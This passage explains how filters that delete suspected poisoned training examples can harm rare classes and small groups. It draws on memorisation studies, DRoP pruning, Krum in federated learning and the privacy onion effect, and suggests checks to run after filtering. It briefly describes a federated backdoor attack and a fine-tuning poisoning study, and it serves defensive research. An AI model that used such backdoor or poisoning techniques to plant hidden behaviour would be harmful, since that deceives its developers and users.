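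A mislabelled example can look just like a useful example that is the only one of its type, because nothing else in the dataset confirms or contradicts either one. A learning method that ignores both will lose accuracy on the rare types. To learn from the useful examples, it also has to fit some mislabelled ones.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this theory. They defined how strongly a model memorises an example as

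(chance of classifying it correctly after training with it) − (chance of classifying it correctly after training without it)

If networks classify a photograph correctly 95% of the time when trained on it and 20% of the time when not, its memorisation value is 0.75. A typical photograph has a value near 0, because networks can learn to classify it from similar pictures.

Measuring the effect of removing each image directly, by leaving out one at a time, would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so every image was included for some networks and left out for others. This let them use the same networks to estimate the effect for every image.

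On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Training without them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random. The difference is modest, probably in part because the memorised images included mislabelled and ambiguous ones as well as useful rare ones.

In a second experiment, on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images that each raised the chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 pairs of training and test images that met this threshold. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which had only one such training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell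 from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall loss.

A real filter would probably do less damage per deleted image, because the researchers used test results to choose which images to remove. CIFAR-100 also contains many near-duplicates, which accounted for most of the strongest pairs. But over 80% of the pairs had weaker influence, and most of these were different photographs that looked alike.

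The same search found only 35 pairs on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. Deleting unusual digits should therefore do little harm, and tests of filters on MNIST may understate the harm filtering would do on more varied data. The 2017 certificate's assumption that deleting clean outliers barely changes the model is also more plausible for digits than for photographs.

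The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that the theory's proofs use special settings and may not apply to more typical datasets, and that when many labels are wrong, memorising them may make the model worse. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare features can help a model handle new combinations of them. If so, deleting rare examples could also harm the model on combinations that were not in the training set.

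Reweighting keeps some of the information in a suspicious example, but limiting an example's influence can also harm small groups. Differentially private training, which limits the length of each example's gradient, has this effect. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) partly addresses the problem by setting a minimum for the limit. This reduced the suppression of small groups' gradients and improved accuracy on the worst-performing class.

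### When whole classes disappear

Some developers prune training data to save computing time, not to stop attacks. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) examines how this affects individual classes, and its results show how badly average accuracy can hide damage to one class. Most of the methods it tests score examples by difficulty or uncertainty and delete those that seem least useful, often the easy ones, so the results don't directly show what a poison filter would do.

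Dynamic Uncertainty measures how much a network's confidence in the correct label varies during training, and deletes the examples with the least variation. In tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it was arguably the best method by average accuracy, but its accuracy on the worst class was very low. After deleting 90% of CIFAR-100, it had removed some classes entirely. When it deleted most of the data, it tended to remove more from the classes that were already hardest for the network to classify. This may be because confidence also varies little on images that the network never learns.

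Vysogorets and colleagues used a simple model to work out how many examples each class should keep. In it, a classifier uses a single cut-off to separate two classes, one with values centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other with values centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1. If the classes are equally common, the cut-off with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the first class and 12.1% of the second. Training on twice as many examples of the second class moves the cut-off so that it misclassifies 9.1% of each. This lowers the second class's error by 3 percentage points, but raises the average error on equally common classes from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

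Real image classes don't have a single standard deviation, so DRoP uses each class's error rate instead:

1. Train a preliminary model on all the data, and measure its accuracy rₖ on each class k using separate validation images.
2. Keep a share dₖ of each class in proportion to its error rate, 1 − rₖ.
3. If this would require more examples than a class has, keep the whole class and divide the remaining places among the others by the same rule.
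4. Within each class, choose at random which examples to delete.

For example, suppose two classes have 1,000 images each, and the preliminary model's error rate is 10% on one and 30% on the other. To keep 1,000 images in total, DRoP keeps 250 of the easier class and 750 of the harder one. To keep 1,600, the harder class's share would be 1,200, which is more than it has, so DRoP keeps all 1,000 of its images and 600 of the easier class.

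Deleting half the CIFAR-100 data with DRoP raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 points. Giving more weight to the harder classes, without deleting any data, raised worst-class accuracy by 5.7 points. DRoP also improved accuracy on the worst-off group in Waterbirds.

DRoP is not a defence against poisoning, because random deletion within a class would remove only a proportional share of any poisons. But a defender could use class quotas to limit how many examples a poison filter deletes from each class, and suspicion scores to choose which ones. Several filters already do something similar by deleting a fixed share of every class. This prevents a class from disappearing, but a small group within it, such as water birds on land, could still be lost. Quotas based on error rates could also help an attacker who puts poisons in a difficult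 class, since the filter would then delete less of that class.

Newer pruning methods have not solved the problem. *RCAP* (2026) reports that two leading methods do not account for accuracy on the worst-off group, and that harder classes can suffer even when all classes are the same size. In CIFAR-10, for example, images of cats and dogs have higher losses than other images, so a poison filter with one loss threshold for the whole dataset would tend to delete more of them.

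Alex and colleagues give a similar warning about BaDLoss, which deletes examples whose losses change in an unusual way during training. The losses of a class with few examples may be unstable, so BaDLoss may wrongly treat its members as poisons. They did not measure this effect. In tests with one attack at a time, deleting 40% of CIFAR-10 lowered average accuracy from 91.9% to 85.1%. Average accuracy on the traffic signs fell less, from 97.6% to 94.7%.

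### Honest participants with unusual data

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. The server can't inspect the data, so some defences look for unusual changes instead. If the server rejects a participant's changes, the model learns nothing from that participant's data in that round.

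*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) simulated this with 200 participants and the CIFAR-10 images. An attacker wanted the model to classify Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 has no pictures of these planes, so the researchers also gave correctly labelled ones to ten honest participants.

Krum accepts only the change that is closest to the others, while Multi-Krum accepts several. In tests, Krum never selected the attacker, but it also never selected any of the ten honest participants whose data included Southwest planes. Multi-Krum occasionally selected some of the ten, but only when more than one of them took part in the same round, because a single participant with unusual data looked like an outlier.

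In another experiment, the researchers divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 participants and gave one honest participant 588 extra photographs of planes from another airline, WOW. They measured fairness by dividing the model's lowest accuracy on any participant's data by its highest, so a ratio of 1 means the model is equally accurate for everyone. Krum kept the attacker out but also rejected the participant with the extra photographs, so the model did badly on WOW planes and the ratio was low. Without a defence, the ratio was higher, but the backdoor worked.

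Adding noise to the combined model also weakened the backdoor. But as Wang and colleagues increased the noise, accuracy fell more on Southwest planes than on ordinary planes or on the test set as a whole.

Rejecting unusual honest data can also make a model less secure. In the same study, the attacks became weaker when honest participants held more of the unusual examples with correct labels, probably because training on those examples partly undid the backdoor. The attacks still worked fairly well when honest participants held half of them. A filter that deletes correctly labelled rare examples therefore removes part of the defence. In the email example, deleting the top 1% leaves about 50 poisons and 50 rare emails. If the poisons concern the same kind of message as the rare emails, the ratio of poisoned to correctly labelled examples is the same as before.

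Krum is an especially strict filter because it discards all but one change in each round. But in 2025, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also found a risk to small groups when they tested other federated defences, including a trimmed mean.

### Deleting outliers creates new ones

Whether an example is an outlier depends on the other examples. If two photographs of a rare dog breed are each other's nearest neighbours, deleting one leaves the other more isolated. If the filter runs again, it may delete that one too.

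*The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect in membership inference, a privacy attack in which someone tries to work out whether a particular example was in a model's training set. Outliers are the easiest to identify because models tend to memorise them, so a developer might hope to protect privacy by deleting the most exposed examples.

In one study, researchers used 200,000 networks to measure how exposed each CIFAR-10 training image was to an attack that identifies which images a network was trained on. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed images, a tenth of the training set, and trained new networks on the rest. They set the attack to wrongly identify only one in 10,000 images from outside the training set. Before the deletion, it recognised 1.5% of all the training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that would remain. If deletion had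 no side effects, the rate after retraining should have been about 0.1%. It was 0.6%, because some images that had been safe were now exposed.

The smaller dataset did not explain this. When Carlini and colleagues deleted 5,000 images at random, or the 5,000 least exposed, the attack worked about as well as before. Deleting the most exposed images in 50 rounds of 100, remeasuring each time, gave almost the same result as deleting them all at once.

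For individual images, the researchers measured the attack's advantage, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attack that is always right. For the ten images whose exposure rose most, excluding any with duplicates, the average advantage rose from 0.42 to 0.80, so the attacker's guesses were right about 90% of the time instead of 71%. Deleting only 25 carefully chosen images for each of the ten produced more than half of this rise. A few similar but more extreme images had apparently been protecting each one from the attack. For ten randomly chosen images, 25 deletions each raised the average advantage by only 0.08.

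These results concern privacy, but they suggest a risk for poison filters that work in rounds. A filter that deletes a fixed share of the data in every round will always find more outliers, even after all the poisons are gone. It needs a rule for when to stop, such as the limit on variance in the gradual reweighting method described earlier.

In *The Impact of Generalization Techniques*, Hassanpour, Zarei and colleagues (2024) deleted 5,000 exposed images three times, retraining after each deletion. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and deliberately biased versions of both. Accuracy fell, while the success of membership inference stayed the same or fell slightly. Deleting the outliers could also increase the models' bias, which the researchers think happened because accuracy fell more for underrepresented groups. The three deletions removed 30% of the training set, so part of the loss of accuracy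 may be due to having less data.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that removing some people's personal information from a language model's training data can lead the model to memorise other people's. But the effect depends on what the developer removes. In another experiment, they studied 177 email addresses that models could reproduce only after further training on other text. When they removed the later text that contained the same names and retrained, the models no longer reproduced 167 of the addresses.

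### What to measure after filtering

The simplest check is to report accuracy for every class and every known group. Suppose a model's accuracy on three equally common classes is 95%, 90% and 40% before filtering, and 97%, 95% and 33% after. The average is 75% both times, but accuracy on the worst class fell by 7 points and the gap between the best and worst classes grew from 55 to 64 points. Vysogorets and colleagues report worst-class accuracy and this gap, along with the standard deviation across classes.

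A small group needs enough test examples for its accuracy to be measured reliably. If a group makes up 1% of a test set of 1,000, it has only ten examples, and a single error changes its accuracy by 10 points. A developer may have to collect more examples for such groups. It also helps to run the filter on data without known poisons, as Li and colleagues did with TraceGuard, and to measure which groups lose the most examples.

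Accuracy tests can't reveal harm to groups that nobody has thought to label, so people should also review a random sample of the deleted examples. If reviewers judge 190 of 200 to be genuine, about 95% of all deleted examples were probably genuine, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Reviewers can also record features such as language, topic and source. If 1% of the whole dataset is in a certain language but 20% of the deleted examples are, the filter is deleting examples in that language at 20 times the average rate.

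Reviewers may count some poisoned examples as genuine, because people can't see some triggers. A sample of 200 may also miss a very small group, so a developer could draw extra examples from rare sources or clusters. Keeping the deleted data is worthwhile because it lets the developer restore any genuine examples the reviewers find.

A third check is to delete as many examples at random as the filter removed and train another model on the rest. Draganov and colleagues included a control that deleted a random 10% of the examples. This helps show whether the filter harms a group by deleting particular examples or only by making the dataset smaller. Suppose accuracy on a small group is 70% with all the data, 68% after random deletion and 55% after filtering. Only 2 of the 15 points lost after filtering can then be attributed to having less data. The random deletion should remove the same number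 from each class as the filter does, and the developer should repeat it several times because results for a small group can vary by chance.

Comparing a filter with random deletion also shows whether it finds poisons better than chance, as in the tests of TraceGuard. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), deleting the half of a fine-tuning set with the highest losses removed 48% of the poisons, while random deletion would have removed about 50%. The set had 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, so the filter deleted about 48 poisons and 4,950 clean examples.

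Even a filter that deletes the right amount of data can delete the wrong examples. In one test by Li and colleagues, half of an image-text dataset was poisoned. A comparison filter was given this proportion and deleted half the data, but it removed only 50.8% of the poisons, about as many as random deletion would have. TraceGuard also deleted half the data and removed 92.1% of the poisons.
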